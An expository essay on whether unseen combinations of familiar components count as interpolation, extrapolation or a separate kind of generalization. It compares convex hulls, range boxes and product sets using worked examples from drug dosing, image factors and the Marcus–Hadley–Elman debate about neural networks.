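# Whether novel combinations of familiar components count as interpolation or extrapolation

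## The question and the regions it turns on

Interpolation means estimating something that lies between known data points, and extrapolation means estimating something beyond them. The two are easy to tell apart when each data point is a single number. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained image generators on drawings of circles whose radii were whole numbers from 5 to 20 pixels. Drawing a circle of radius 12.5 then requires interpolation, and drawing one of radius 25 requires extrapolation.

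Most inputs differ in more than one way, which makes "interpolation" and "extrapolation" harder to apply. Suppose a model is trained on pictures of red squares, red circles and blue circles, then tested on a blue square. The color and the shape are both familiar, but their combination is new. Researchers disagree about whether the model is interpolating, extrapolating or doing some third thing. The choice of word matters because people expect models to do well between their data points and badly beyond them.

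Recent papers give very different answers. Aragam, Lyu and Yang (2026), in *Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation*, study a generator with two hidden quantities, both zero in a base condition. Training covers the base condition, (0, 0), and shifts of one quantity at a time to a value a, giving (a, 0) and (0, a). They call generating data for (a, a) extrapolation. *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* (2026), on learned simulators of charged particles, poses a similar task, a mixture of charges that never occurred together in training. It attributes success to interpolation, on the grounds that each particle's charge already appeared in training, so the same local functions apply to familiar values. Sethi and colleagues use neither word for such tasks and list "composition" as a separate form of generalization.

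This disagreement is mostly about which region around the training data to use, rather than what happened in the experiments. Interpolation means falling inside the region and extrapolation means falling outside it. The blue square lies inside only some of the possible regions.

### Factors, components and combinations

A factor is one way inputs can vary, such as colour or shape, and a component is one value of a factor, such as red. A combination takes one component from each factor, so two colours and two shapes make four combinations. Factors can also be numerical, such as the radius of a circle or the dose of a drug. In language, the components are words or rules.

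The training support is the set of combinations that training can contain. In the toy example it has three members: red square, red circle and blue circle. Adding more pictures of the same combinations does not enlarge it, so ten thousand photographs of red squares contribute only one member. A new photograph of a red square still shows a seen combination, and classifying it is the ordinary test that any image classifier faces. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) defines training supports this way, over combinations of concept values, not single images.

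The blue square is an unseen combination because each of its components occurred in training, but never together. Responding correctly to an unseen combination is recombination, which researchers usually call compositional generalization.

Whether a combination counts as unseen depends on which factors define it. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, give an example from Shapes3D, a collection of computer-drawn scenes that vary in the size, shape and colour of an object and in the colours of the floor and the wall. Their task is to identify only the object's size, shape and colour, so a picture of a small blue cube tests recombination if no small blue cube appeared in training, whatever the colour of the wall.

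It can also be unclear whether a combination is unseen or just rare. Aragam and colleagues draw their training data from bell-shaped distributions centred on (0, 0), (a, 0) and (0, a). These distributions never fall to zero, so values near (a, a) are extremely unlikely in training but not impossible.

The product set contains every possible combination of the components seen in training. For colours and shapes, it pairs every colour that occurred with every shape that occurred. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) defines the same set for any number of factors by projecting the training set onto each factor separately and then taking all combinations of the projections. The blue square belongs to the product set, but a green square does not, because green never occurred.

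*SEDGE* (2026), which concerns generating data to meet new combinations of specifications, gives the reason for drawing a line here. If a specification has occurred in at least one combination, the data contain some evidence of its effect, but if it has never occurred, its effect is completely unknown and no method can generate the corresponding samples. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) draws the same line in its problem statement, where the test includes combinations from outside the training support but only from the product set. Its running example is Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs with two factors, the type of bird and the background. The training data contain waterbirds on water, landbirds on land and landbirds on water. The test adds waterbirds on land, which, like the blue square, are a new combination of familiar components.

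Some combinations in the product set may make no sense. If the factors are the positions of two solid balls, the product set can include both balls in the same place. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) therefore allows the target set to leave out incompatible combinations, and *SEDGE* requires the new combination to have a positive probability in the population the data come from.

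The product set is attractive because it is large. Aragam and colleagues need one base condition plus one more for each hidden quantity, so 20 quantities require 21 training conditions. There are 2 to the power of 20 ways, a little over a million, to shift some of those quantities and leave the others alone. A model that recombines reliably would cover all of them from the 21 training conditions.

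### The range box and the convex hull

Numerical factors bring in two more regions. One is the range box, which contains every point whose coordinates each lie between the lowest and highest values seen for that coordinate. If the training circles have radii from 5 to 20 and horizontal positions from −18 to 18, the box contains a circle of radius 12.5 at position 3, even if no training circle had that radius. The product set would then exclude the circle, because it contains only combinations of seen values.

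The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the training points, with weights that are non-negative and sum to one. The hull of two points is the line segment between them, and the hull of three points is a filled triangle (unless they lie on one line). For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A weighted average can't be larger than the largest number in it or smaller than the smallest, so the hull lies within the range box.

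A small numerical example shows how these regions differ. Suppose the training data cover the points (x, 0) and (0, y), with x and y ranging from 0 to 1, so that one factor is always zero while the other varies. Real studies use this design. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, aim to predict the effects of drug combinations from the responses to single drugs. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, train a network on pictures of two small figures, one of which keeps a fixed form while the other changes.

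Each factor takes every value from 0 to 1 in training, so here the product set and the range box are both the unit square. The hull is the triangle within that square where x + y is at most 1. The coordinates of every training point add up to at most 1, so those of any weighted average of training points do too. Every point (x, y) in the triangle is also in the hull, because it is the average of the training points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) with weights x, y and 1 − x − y.

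The point (0.4, 0.4) is not in the training data, because both factors are above zero, but it lies inside the hull because weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 produce it. The point (0.8, 0.8) requires weights of 0.8, 0.8 and −0.6. Weights in the hull cannot be negative, so this point lies outside it, though still inside the box and the affine hull, the larger region that includes points with negative weights. The point (1.3, 0.2) lies outside both the hull and the box because its first coordinate is higher than any in training.

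| Point | Both components familiar (product set)? | In the range box? | In the convex hull? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4) | yes | yes | yes |
| (0.8, 0.8) | yes | yes | no |
| (1.3, 0.2) | no | no | no |
| (0.5, 0.2), if training skipped all values of x from 0.45 to 0.55 | no | yes | yes |

The added case in the last row has a gap in the training data. The hull is still the same triangle because its corners have not moved, but it now contains a point with an unfamiliar component. It still excludes (0.8, 0.8), whose components are both familiar. So a point can be in the hull without being in the product set, and vice versa. For a pharmacologist who has tested two drugs separately at every dose from 0 to 1, (0.4, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.8) are the same type of question. Both are in the product set, but only (0.4, 0.4) is in the hull.

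With two factors, the triangle covers half the square. If training varies each of n factors alone, the hull consists of the points in the box whose coordinates sum to at most 1. It fills 1/n! of the box, which is a sixth for three factors and about one part in 3.6 million for ten. Under this design, nearly all unseen combinations of many factors lie outside the hull.

A broader training set enlarges the convex hull. Lachapelle and colleagues generate pictures of two balls whose heights range from 0 to 1, leaving out only those in which both balls are in the upper half. The training support is L-shaped, and the missing part is a square with sides of 0.5. The hull's edge from (1, 0.5) to (0.5, 1) cuts this square in half diagonally. A picture with both balls at height 0.7 lies inside the hull, while one with both at 0.8 lies outside, even though the training set contains many pictures of each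 ball at each of these heights.

Even specialists can easily confuse the two regions. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which reviews how software agents cope with environments they did not train in, uses "combinatorial interpolation" for test cases inside the hull of the training set but outside the training set itself. In its example, an agent trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. The survey lists friction 0.5 with gravity 0.5 or 0.9 as combinatorial interpolation. But the hull is the triangle from the earlier example, flipped, and contains only points whose coordinates sum to at least 1.5. These two sum to 1.0 and 1.4, so they lie in the range box but outside the hull, and the survey's own definition would make them extrapolation. They do fit its informal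 description, values "seen independently but not in combination", which describes the product set.

### Colours and shapes as numbers

Red and blue have no average until some code turns them into numbers. A common choice is the one-hot code, a vector with a 1 for the value that is present and a 0 for every other value of the factor. For several factors one writes the codes one after another, as Mahajan and colleagues do for the birds and their backgrounds. With the coordinates in the order red, blue, square, circle, the toy example becomes:

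- red square: (1, 0, 1, 0)
- red circle: (1, 0, 0, 1)
- blue circle: (0, 1, 0, 1)
- blue square, the unseen combination: (0, 1, 1, 0)

Under this code, no unseen combination lies in the convex hull of the others. Suppose the blue square were a weighted average of other combinations. Its "blue" coordinate is 1, and every other combination has a 0 or 1 there, so the average can equal 1 only if every combination with positive weight is blue. By the same reasoning, every combination with positive weight must also be square. But the only combination that is both blue and square is the blue square itself, which is not among the others, so no such average exists. With more factors, the same argument applies to each factor in turn and shows that every combination with positive weight would have to be the unseen one.

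This is true regardless of the amount of training data. Six factors with ten values each give a million combinations, and if a model has trained on 999,999 of them, the last one still lies outside the hull. Defining extrapolation by the hull of one-hot codes therefore classes every novel combination as extrapolation, so the label cannot separate easy cases from hard ones.

The range box of the same codes gives the opposite result. If a component is present in some training examples and absent from others, its coordinate ranges from 0 to 1, so the blue square lies inside the box. A green square lies outside because its "green" coordinate is 1, and that coordinate was always 0 in training. The valid one-hot codes inside the box are exactly those in the product set.

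A different code can also move a combination into the hull. If we add triangles to the toy example, we could number triangles 0, squares 1 and circles 2, with blue as 1. If training includes blue triangles at (1, 0) and blue circles at (1, 2), then the blue square at (1, 1) is their midpoint and counts as interpolation. The pictures are the same as before, but the new numbering places squares halfway between triangles and circles, which few people would defend.

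One of the older uses of "interpolation" in this debate is based on the product set. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, a critique of neural networks as models of the human mind, describes each input as a list of features that are either on or off. An input lies in what Marcus calls the training space if each of its feature values occurred somewhere in training, and he informally calls generalization within that space interpolation. He was aware that this is not the same as averaging. If training contains only [1 0 1] and [0 1 1], then [1 1 1] lies in the training space, since each of its values has occurred. But no weighted sum of the two training items produces it, because getting a 1 in each of the first two positions requires one full copy of each item, which puts a 2 in the third.

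### Factor space and input space

So far every point has been a list of factor values, but a vision model receives a grid of pixels. The factor space has one dimension per numerical factor (or one per component, under a one-hot code), while the input space has one dimension for each number that enters the model. In Lachapelle and colleagues' pictures of the two balls that move up and down, the factor space has two dimensions, one for each ball's height. Each picture has 64 by 64 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so the input space has 12,288 dimensions.

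The region between two examples in factor space differs from the region between them in input space. Suppose two pictures show the same ball, one at height 0.2 and one at height 0.6. The midpoint in factor space is a ball at height 0.4, while the midpoint in input space is a picture of two faint balls, one at each of the original heights. The ball at 0.4 is a clear case of interpolation in height, but its picture is far from the average of the two pictures.

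In a pure black-and-white picture, every pixel is 0 or 1, so the one-hot proof applies again. A weighted average of training pictures can match a new picture only if every picture with positive weight agrees with it at every pixel. Any picture that differs from every training picture, even by one pixel, therefore lies outside their hull. This is true of a black-and-white version of the blue square, and also of another drawing of a familiar shape with a slightly shakier edge. Colour photographs are less extreme, but Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, found that ordinary new images almost always lie outside the pixel hull of the training images too. Lying outside that hull therefore does not distinguish recombinations from other new images.

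The range box fails in input space because it leaves out almost nothing, whereas the other region leaves out nearly everything new. Pixel brightness has a fixed minimum and maximum, so *Over-parameterization* (2022) treats the domain of an image classifier as a bounded hypercube, a box in many dimensions. Once every pixel has reached both extremes somewhere in the training pictures, their range box contains every possible picture, including green squares and random static.

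A neural network turns its input into successive lists of internal numbers, and one can also compute a hull for any of these lists. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, did so for the last list before the output and found most test samples inside the hull of the training samples. *Over-parameterization* used a 64-dimensional feature space and still found that image classification requires significant extrapolation. Reducing an image to fewer, more meaningful numbers therefore does not by itself determine whether a new image falls inside the hull. Bonnasse-Gahot also found that accuracy was more closely related to a sample's closeness to the training data than to whether it lay inside the hull.

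## Three classifications in use and what each predicts

Researchers classify the blue square in three ways. Some call it interpolation because both of its components are familiar. Others call it extrapolation because no training example combines them. A third group uses both words only for unseen values of a single factor, such as a size absent from training, and gives recombination its own name. Models are usually expected to succeed at interpolation and fail at extrapolation, so the first two labels imply predictions that need evidence.

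### Interpolation: every component is familiar

Marcus distinguished inputs with only familiar components from those with unfamiliar ones when he argued against some psychologists' hope that neural networks could replace theories in which the mind applies rules to variables. He argued that people extend rules to items they have never encountered, but that the networks then in use could not do so outside the training space, where inputs have at least one unfamiliar feature value.

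Marcus's main experiment used a very simple rule, copying the input. The inputs were strings of ten binary digits, and the network had ten input, ten hidden and ten output units. When he trained it on all 1,024 possible strings, it mastered the task. He then trained a network only on even numbers, whose last binary digit is 0, and tested it on odd numbers, whose last digit is 1. It copied the first nine digits and put a 0 at the end, so ten 1s came back as nine 1s and a 0. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units, the number of hidden layers or the order of the examples did not help. People who informally tried a five-digit version consistently copied the final 1.

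The failure follows from how these networks learn. Back-propagation, the standard training method, changes a connection's weight by the learning rate times the receiving unit's error signal times the sending unit's activation. During training on even numbers, the last input unit's activation is always zero, so the weight change is also zero and the connections from that unit keep their random starting weights.

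The correct value of the last output unit is 0 in every training example, so the unit learns to stay off. The formula for its incoming connections has no term for the other nine output units, so their success at copying does not carry over to it. Marcus argued that people generalize differently from the network, but he did not think the network's answer was wrong in any absolute sense, since it fits the training data perfectly.

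Marcus first trained a network to copy all ten digits, including strings that ended in 1, and then trained it to reverse strings using only even numbers. Despite the training on copying, the network could not reverse odd numbers. Strings ending in 1 were inside the training space for copying but not for reversing, so whether a component is familiar can depend on the task.

These experiments test unfamiliar components, so they don't show what happens with the blue square. The last digit was 0 throughout training, so the product set, the range box and both hulls contain only strings that end in 0. An odd number therefore lies outside every region in the previous section, and copying one is extrapolation under every definition.

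Marcus's evidence on familiar components is mixed. He describes a network that Hinton built in 1986 to learn family relationships, such as who is whose mother. It trained on 100 of 104 facts about two families and got three of the remaining four right in one run and all four in another. The network already had a unit for every person and relationship in those facts. A new person would have needed a new unit and been outside the training space.

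Parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, is a less encouraging case. Changing any digit reverses the answer, so a network gains little from having seen each digit's value in other strings. Marcus cites an experiment in which a network failed at parity inside the training space. He concluded that success inside that space depends on the function, the number of hidden units and the learning rate, among other details. So when he calls a task interpolation, he rules out one cause of failure, an unseen component, but does not predict success.

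*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a more definite forecast. It ranks tests by how hard they are likely to be for software agents:

1. values between familiar ones on an ordered scale
2. unseen combinations that involve a categorical factor, such as colour
3. values beyond the familiar range on an ordered scale
4. entirely new categories

The survey also predicts that a test gets harder as more factors are recombined or extended. It describes standard methods as unlikely to succeed at all on tests that involve extrapolation, because there is no reason to expect an agent to behave correctly at values it has never seen.

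Because of this forecast, the survey's confusion about the convex hull has practical consequences. Under the survey's stated definition, friction 0.5 with gravity 0.5 is extrapolation, and standard methods will probably fail. But the survey labels this case "combinatorial interpolation", and under that label standard methods are much more likely to work.

The survey's pessimistic forecast is based on unseen values, but the agent has seen friction at 0.5 and gravity at 0.5, just never together. The product set therefore fits the forecast better than the hull does. For categorical factors, the survey already replaces the hull with the list of values sampled in training, so the blue square counts as combinatorial interpolation.

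Two tests with the same label can differ in difficulty. The survey compares a training set in which friction and gravity sometimes vary together with one in which either friction or gravity always stays fixed. In the second case, the agent cannot learn that the two factors vary independently, and according to the survey, every form of generalization should become harder.

### Extrapolation: the combination lies outside the data

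Statisticians have long worried about new cases in which each variable looks ordinary but the combination does not. Suppose a study covers adults between 150 and 200 cm tall who weigh between 45 and 120 kg. Someone who is 198 cm tall and weighs 46 kg is within both ranges but unlike anyone in the study. Regression textbooks call a prediction for such a person hidden extrapolation. A University of Texas statistics page illustrates it with a new point outside a rough ellipse of data, and describes it as harder to detect than predicting too far ahead in time.

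*The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006) addresses the same problem in political science for "what if" questions, such as what would have happened under a different policy. It uses the convex hull to separate interpolation from extrapolation, and proves that inferences depend more on the choice of model the farther they are from the data. Two models that both fit the data well can give very different answers about a distant case.

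This can happen with the pharmacologist's two drugs from the previous section, which were each tested alone. Suppose the response to doses x and y is either 1 + x + 2y or (1 + x)(1 + 2y). The two formulas agree whenever one dose is zero, so the single-drug data cannot distinguish them. For combined doses, they differ by 2xy. They predict 2.2 and 2.52 at (0.4, 0.4), and 3.4 and 4.68 at (0.8, 0.8).

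The disagreement is four times as large at the second point, which is outside the hull, as at the first, which is inside. It increases smoothly across the boundary, but the hull test only classifies points as inside or outside.

Leverage, a more gradual measure, describes how strongly random noise in the training data affects a prediction. JMP's *Extrapolation Control Metrics* (2021), part of the statistics program's documentation, gives the formula h = x(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵀ, where each row of X describes a training example and x describes the new case. One of the program's rules flags a prediction as extrapolation if its leverage exceeds the largest leverage in the training data times a multiplier the user can set.

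Suppose the model predicts a number for each picture by adding one contribution for the colour and one for the shape, and it trains on one picture each of a blue circle, a red square and a red circle. Its estimate for the blue square is the blue circle's value plus the red square's value minus the red circle's value. The weights are 1, 1 and −1, and the blue square's leverage is the sum of their squares, which is 3. Each training combination has a leverage of 1. With ten thousand pictures of each combination, every leverage would be ten thousand times smaller, but the blue square's would still be three times the others.

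If the multiplier is 2, the rule flags the blue square as extrapolation. Yet its estimate has only three times the variance of the estimate for a training combination, and with enough pictures both variances become negligible. This assumes that the contributions of colour and shape add. If the model also allows an interaction between them, it has four coefficients to estimate from three combinations. The matrix in the formula then has no inverse, and the data place no constraint on the blue square's value.

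Some machine-learning researchers qualify the word "extrapolation" to show that the components are familiar. Lachapelle and colleagues coined "Cartesian-product extrapolation" for generating pictures outside the training support but inside the product set. They draw the boundary at the training support, so a picture with both balls at height 0.7 counts as extrapolation even though it lies inside the hull.

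Šola and colleagues call predictions like theirs about drug combinations "combinatorial extrapolation", and these predictions also stay within the product set. Marcus would call them interpolation if each value counts as a feature value in his sense.

### Recombination as a separate kind of generalization

Wiedemer and colleagues avoid this clash by looking at each factor separately. If every component in the test occurred in training, they call the problem compositional. If training left out values from the middle of a factor's range, the problem is interpolation, and if it left out values from either end, the problem is extrapolation. Testing on medium-sized objects after training on small and large ones is interpolation, while testing on a new pairing of a familiar size and a familiar colour is compositional.

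Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, turned a similar scheme into a benchmark. Their models look at a picture and estimate its factor values, such as the size and position of an object. The benchmark divides the pictures into training and test sets in four ways, each with about 30% of the pictures for training:

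- **Composition:** training leaves out one corner of the space of factor values, so the test combines familiar values in ways that never occurred.
- **Interpolation:** training skips values at regular intervals, and each test picture has at least one skipped value.
- **Extrapolation:** training leaves out all values above a threshold, and each test picture has at least one of them.
- **Random:** chance decides which pictures go into training, which provides a baseline.

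Interpolation and extrapolation in this sense require ordered values. Schott and colleagues therefore do not hold out any shapes, because a heart is neither between a square and an ellipse nor beyond them. When every factor is categorical, a new input can only recombine familiar components or contain an unfamiliar one.

The table below applies these definitions to the two drugs. Under Marcus's definition, each dose counts as a separate feature value. In the third column of test cases, the training data included no doses of the first drug from 0.45 to 0.55.

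| Whose usage | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.8, 0.8) | (0.5, 0.2), with a gap | (1.3, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | interpolation | interpolation | extrapolation | extrapolation |
| King and Zeng | interpolation | extrapolation | interpolation | extrapolation |
| Lachapelle and colleagues; Šola and colleagues | extrapolation | extrapolation | outside their target set | outside their target set |
| Wiedemer and colleagues; Schott and colleagues | recombination | recombination | interpolation | extrapolation |

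Giving recombination a separate name removes some of the confusion, but the name still covers very different tests. For example, it covers the random split, which Schott and colleagues use as the ordinary baseline. Their datasets have one picture for each combination of factor values, and no picture is in both training and test. Every test picture therefore shows a combination missing from training, although its individual values very probably all occurred there.

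The random and composition splits differ in how much of each combination is new. In a dataset with one picture for every combination of six factors, each with five values, any two values of different factors, such as a particular size and a particular colour, appear together in 5⁴ = 625 pictures. If 30% of the pictures are chosen at random for training, the chance that all 625 end up in the test set is about 0.7⁶²⁵, or less than one in 10⁹⁶. The model will therefore almost certainly see every pair of values together in training and only has to handle new combinations of all six. The composition split leaves a whole region out of training, so the test can depend on values that never appeared together there.

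### What each label predicts

Optimism about interpolation is justified when there is one factor and the function is smooth. Suppose someone measures a curve at regular intervals and joins neighbouring points with straight lines. The error is at most Mh²/8, where h is the interval and M is the largest absolute value of the curve's second derivative, which measures how sharply it bends. Halving the interval cuts this bound to a quarter. With enough measurements, the estimate can be made as accurate as needed, even without knowing the curve's formula.

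This guarantee does not carry over to unseen combinations. If the pharmacologist tests each drug alone at a thousand doses instead of ten, the two formulas still fit all the data and still disagree by 0.32 at (0.4, 0.4). That point is still at least 0.4 from the nearest single-drug measurement. King and Zeng's test classes it as interpolation because it is inside the convex hull, but it has no close neighbours on either side to determine the answer. The pharmacologist can reduce the disagreement only by testing some combinations or learning something about how the drugs act together.

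The expectation that extrapolation will fail is also unreliable. Suppose the pharmacologist knows from other evidence that the effects of the two drugs add. The response at (0.8, 0.8) is then the response to the first drug alone, plus the response to the second alone, minus the response to neither, or 1.8 + 2.6 − 1 = 3.4. This is exactly right even though the point is outside the hull. Knowing that the effects add does not help predict the response at (1.3, 0.2), because nobody has measured the first drug at 1.3, and its effect might keep rising, level off or reverse.

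An unseen combination differs from both standard cases. In single-factor interpolation, denser data of the same kind can make up for not knowing the rule. With an unseen combination, denser data cannot make up for that, but knowing how the components combine may be enough. Beyond the range of a factor, knowing how the components combine does not reveal the effect of the new value.

Researchers can call a task extrapolation and also prove that a model will succeed at it. Lachapelle and colleagues prove this for models that build a picture by adding a separate image for each object, under further conditions on the objects and the training data. Šola and colleagues prove it for a model of interactions with a particular structure, and describe combinatorial extrapolation as "straightforward" if the effects of the factors only add. Both proofs rely on assumptions about how the components combine,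 which justify the predictions in place of the nearby data used in ordinary interpolation.

There is still a good argument for using "extrapolation" to warn readers that the usual evidence of a good model is missing, without implying that the prediction will be wrong. A good fit to the training data is little evidence that a model's assumption is right, as the two drug formulas show. King and Zeng make this complaint about research on extreme counterfactuals, where they say conclusions can rest on speculation hidden in convenient assumptions. Šola and colleagues have a similar problem with their own method, which usually includes just one interaction term. They note that it is hard to tell from single-factor data whether this choice matters, and they recommend checking it on data from outside the training sample.

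Marcus's use of "interpolation" is compatible with this warning, because he left open whether a model succeeds inside the training space. The reinforcement-learning survey goes further and ranks unseen combinations as easier than values beyond the familiar range. This ranking is plausible when the components act separately, because only their combination is then new to the agent. But it doesn't always hold. A network can fail at parity on new strings even though every digit is familiar, and a linear model can predict correctly beyond its data if the true relationship is linear.

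Treating recombination as its own category does not predict performance unless the model is also specified. Wiedemer and colleagues trained two kinds of network on the same pictures of two small figures, then tested both on the same new pairs of figures, which count as recombination for either network. An ordinary network fitted the training pictures but failed on the new pairs. A network with the correct rule for overlaying the figures built in succeeded, as their theorem predicts under its stated conditions.

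## What counts as a familiar component

Every classification so far begins with a list of factors that someone has to choose. A different list can change the classification even when the training data, the test case and the model stay the same.

### The same point in different coordinates

Suppose a pharmacologist has measured the response to no drugs, to one unit of a first drug and to one unit of a second. As pairs of doses (x, y), the training data are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the question is what happens at (1, 1). Both doses are familiar, so this is recombination. But the pharmacologist could also describe each case by the total dose, u, and the difference between the doses, v:

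| Case | x | y | u = x + y | v = x − y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| training | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| training | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| test | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The total, u, was 0 or 1 in training and is 2 in the test, so the same question is extrapolation under the new description. This description loses no information, since x = (u + v)/2 and y = (u − v)/2.

The label can also change from interpolation to recombination. At (0.5, 0.5), each dose lies between two familiar ones, so the case is interpolation in x and y. The total is 1 and the difference is 0, and both values occurred in training, so the same case is recombination in u and v.

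The convex hull test gives the same result in both descriptions. Converting doses to totals and differences doesn't change the weights in a weighted average of points, so (1, 1) needs weights of 1, 1 and −1 either way, and the negative weight puts it outside the hull. Whether a point lies in the product set or the range box can change, because both depend on the directions of the axes.

The better description may depend on how the drugs work. If they are two brands of the same painkiller, the body responds to the total dose, and nobody has tested a total of 2. Calling (1, 1) a new combination of familiar doses would then hide a possible overdose. If the drugs act separately and their effects add, x and y are the better description, and the three measurements are enough to calculate the effect of (1, 1).

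Two ways of dividing the same objects into components can both make a test case a new combination of familiar components, yet predict different answers for it. Suppose that in training a red circle costs 1 dollar, a red square 3 and a blue circle 6, and the test is to price a blue square. If colour and shape each add a fixed amount, the blue square costs 6 + 3 − 1 = 8 dollars. Now replace shape with family, where red squares and blue circles belong to family A, and red circles and blue squares to family B. The test is still a recombination, because training covers red A, red B and blue A, and the blue square is blue B. But if colour and family each add a fixed amount, it costs 6 + 1 − 3 = 4 dollars. Both rules fit the three known prices exactly, so the prices alone give no reason to prefer shape to family, even though the families look contrived.

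### Coarse and fine components

Whether a picture counts as a recombination also depends on the size of the components. If they are pixel values, almost any picture is a recombination, because each pixel has probably taken each brightness somewhere in a large training set. If they are whole scenes, no picture can be a recombination, because there is only one factor and a new scene is an unfamiliar value of it.

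How a new number is classified also depends on how it is represented. For a model trained on the whole numbers from 0 to 10, 13 is extrapolation if numbers are represented as quantities on a scale. If each number has its own input unit, 13 is an unfamiliar component. If the components are decimal digits, 13 is a new combination of familiar components, because the 1 in the tens place occurred in 10 and the 3 in the units place occurred in 3.

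*Relations between Variables* (Marcus, 2001) explains that this choice also affects what a network can learn. A network with a single input unit for the quantity can copy its input with one connection of weight 1, and it then copies 13 as easily as 8. In a network with one unit per number, the connections for 13 have never been trained. But a network with just one connection from input to output can't learn an arbitrary list, such as the phone number for each position in a phone book.

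The same issue arises in models of reading. Marcus describes one that represents words by groups of three sounds, so a readable word with a new group lies outside its training space. Other models use separate units for each syllable, so a word with more syllables than any training word lies outside their training space. Marcus leaves open whether someone might find an encoding that puts every readable word inside the training space.

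It might seem that only some functions have components at all, which would limit the choice. Wiedemer and colleagues define a compositional function as one that processes each component separately and then combines the results:

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φₖ(zₖ))

Here z₁ to zₖ are the components, the φ functions process them, and C is the composition rule. But as they point out, every function can trivially be written in this form, with φ functions that leave the components unchanged and a C that computes the whole function. Parity is therefore compositional in this sense, even though a network can fail at it on unseen strings. The definition includes every function unless C is restricted. Wiedemer and colleagues restrict C in their theorem by assuming that the model has the same composition rule as the process that made the data.

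### Is "blicket" new?

The size of components mattered in a dispute about a made-up word. Marcus trained a simple recurrent network on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", then tested it on "a blicket is a …". People tend to answer "blicket". This type of network reads one word at a time, predicts the next, and keeps a copy of its previous internal state as a memory. Each word had its own input and output units. The network did not activate the output unit for "blicket". In some runs it activated the unit for another word, such as "rose", and in others no word's unit strongly.

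Marcus concluded that "blicket" was outside the training space and that people, unlike the network, can generalize there. He also trained the network on sentences such as "the bee sniffs the blicket", but this didn't help it complete "a blicket is a …".

Hadley (2001), in *Very Rapid Induction of General Patterns*, replied to Marcus that people may not be leaving their training space. The word "blicket" is new, but English speakers have met all its sounds and letters many times. A network that represents words by such features could produce "blicket" if all of the word's features had occurred in the training nouns. Hadley argued that Marcus would need to show that people represent words only as whole units when they complete the sentence.

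Even if the components are letters, the answer depends on which experience counts as training. Hadley's version of the task uses the nouns "rose", "frog" and "pencil", which contain four of the seven letters in "blicket" but not b, k or t. "Blicket" is a recombination of familiar letters if everything a person has ever read counts as training, but not if only the three sentences count.

Marcus counts a component as familiar only if the learner has met it in the pattern being learned, as in his string-reversal experiment. The rule there turns W X H into H X W and H K X into X K H, and people readily turn S O C into C O S, although none of those letters appeared in the examples. The failed training with the bee supports this stricter standard for a network with one unit per word, but it doesn't show what a network that represents words by their letters would do.

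Marcus also objected that when words are represented by shared features, mixtures of them can be ambiguous. Suppose a network represents Arthur by units 1 and 2, Victoria by 3 and 4, Penny by 1 and 3, and Mike by 2 and 4. To name Penny's children, Arthur and Victoria, it should activate all four units, but Penny and Mike together would produce the same pattern. This is a serious problem when several answers are correct at once, but "a blicket is a …" has only one natural answer.

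Hadley still agreed with Marcus that people don't succeed here by training a network in their heads, but for a different reason. Given "Rose biffle biffle zarple zarple rose" and the same sentence with "frog" in place of "rose", people can complete "Blicket biffle biffle …" within seconds, even though the pattern is new to them. Hadley argued that connections in the brain change too slowly for people to learn the pattern that fast, so they must be combining skills they already have.

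Elman (1998), in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, accepted that networks fail on entirely new features but did not consider this a flaw, since animals fail in the same way. Cats raised without seeing horizontal stripes did not develop neurons that respond to them, and adult Japanese speakers have difficulty telling r from l. Infants who seem to generalize to new syllables in experiments have already heard the component sounds outside the laboratory. Elman called it unrealistic to give every word its own unit, and compared this to a language that gives each word its own sound frequency.

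Elman also showed that a network could predict a familiar noun in a grammatical role where it had never seen that noun. In *Relations between Variables*, Marcus replied that this obscured the issue, because many nouns can fill such a role, while "a blicket is a …" needs a different answer for each new word. That is a fair reply to the experiment, but it doesn't address Elman's complaint about the units. Both sides agree about what a network with one unit per word will do, but disagree about whether it is a fair comparison with people, who know the parts of the word.

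### What could fix the division

One way to define components is by the process that generates the data. In Wiedemer and colleagues' pictures of two small figures, a program draws each figure on its own canvas and then overlays the canvases. Changing one figure has no effect on the other's canvas, which is a clear reason to treat the figures as components. This division doesn't depend on the model or the observer, and researchers can use it to prove results about what the training data determine.

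However, researchers rarely know the generating process outside simulations. Wiedemer and colleagues gave their networks the true factor values, and they acknowledge that in language the composition rule is unknown and has to be learned. Even knowing the program that generated a set of pictures may not determine what their components are, because different programs can produce the same pictures. For example, one program could take the heights of two balls as inputs, and another could take their average height and the distance between them.

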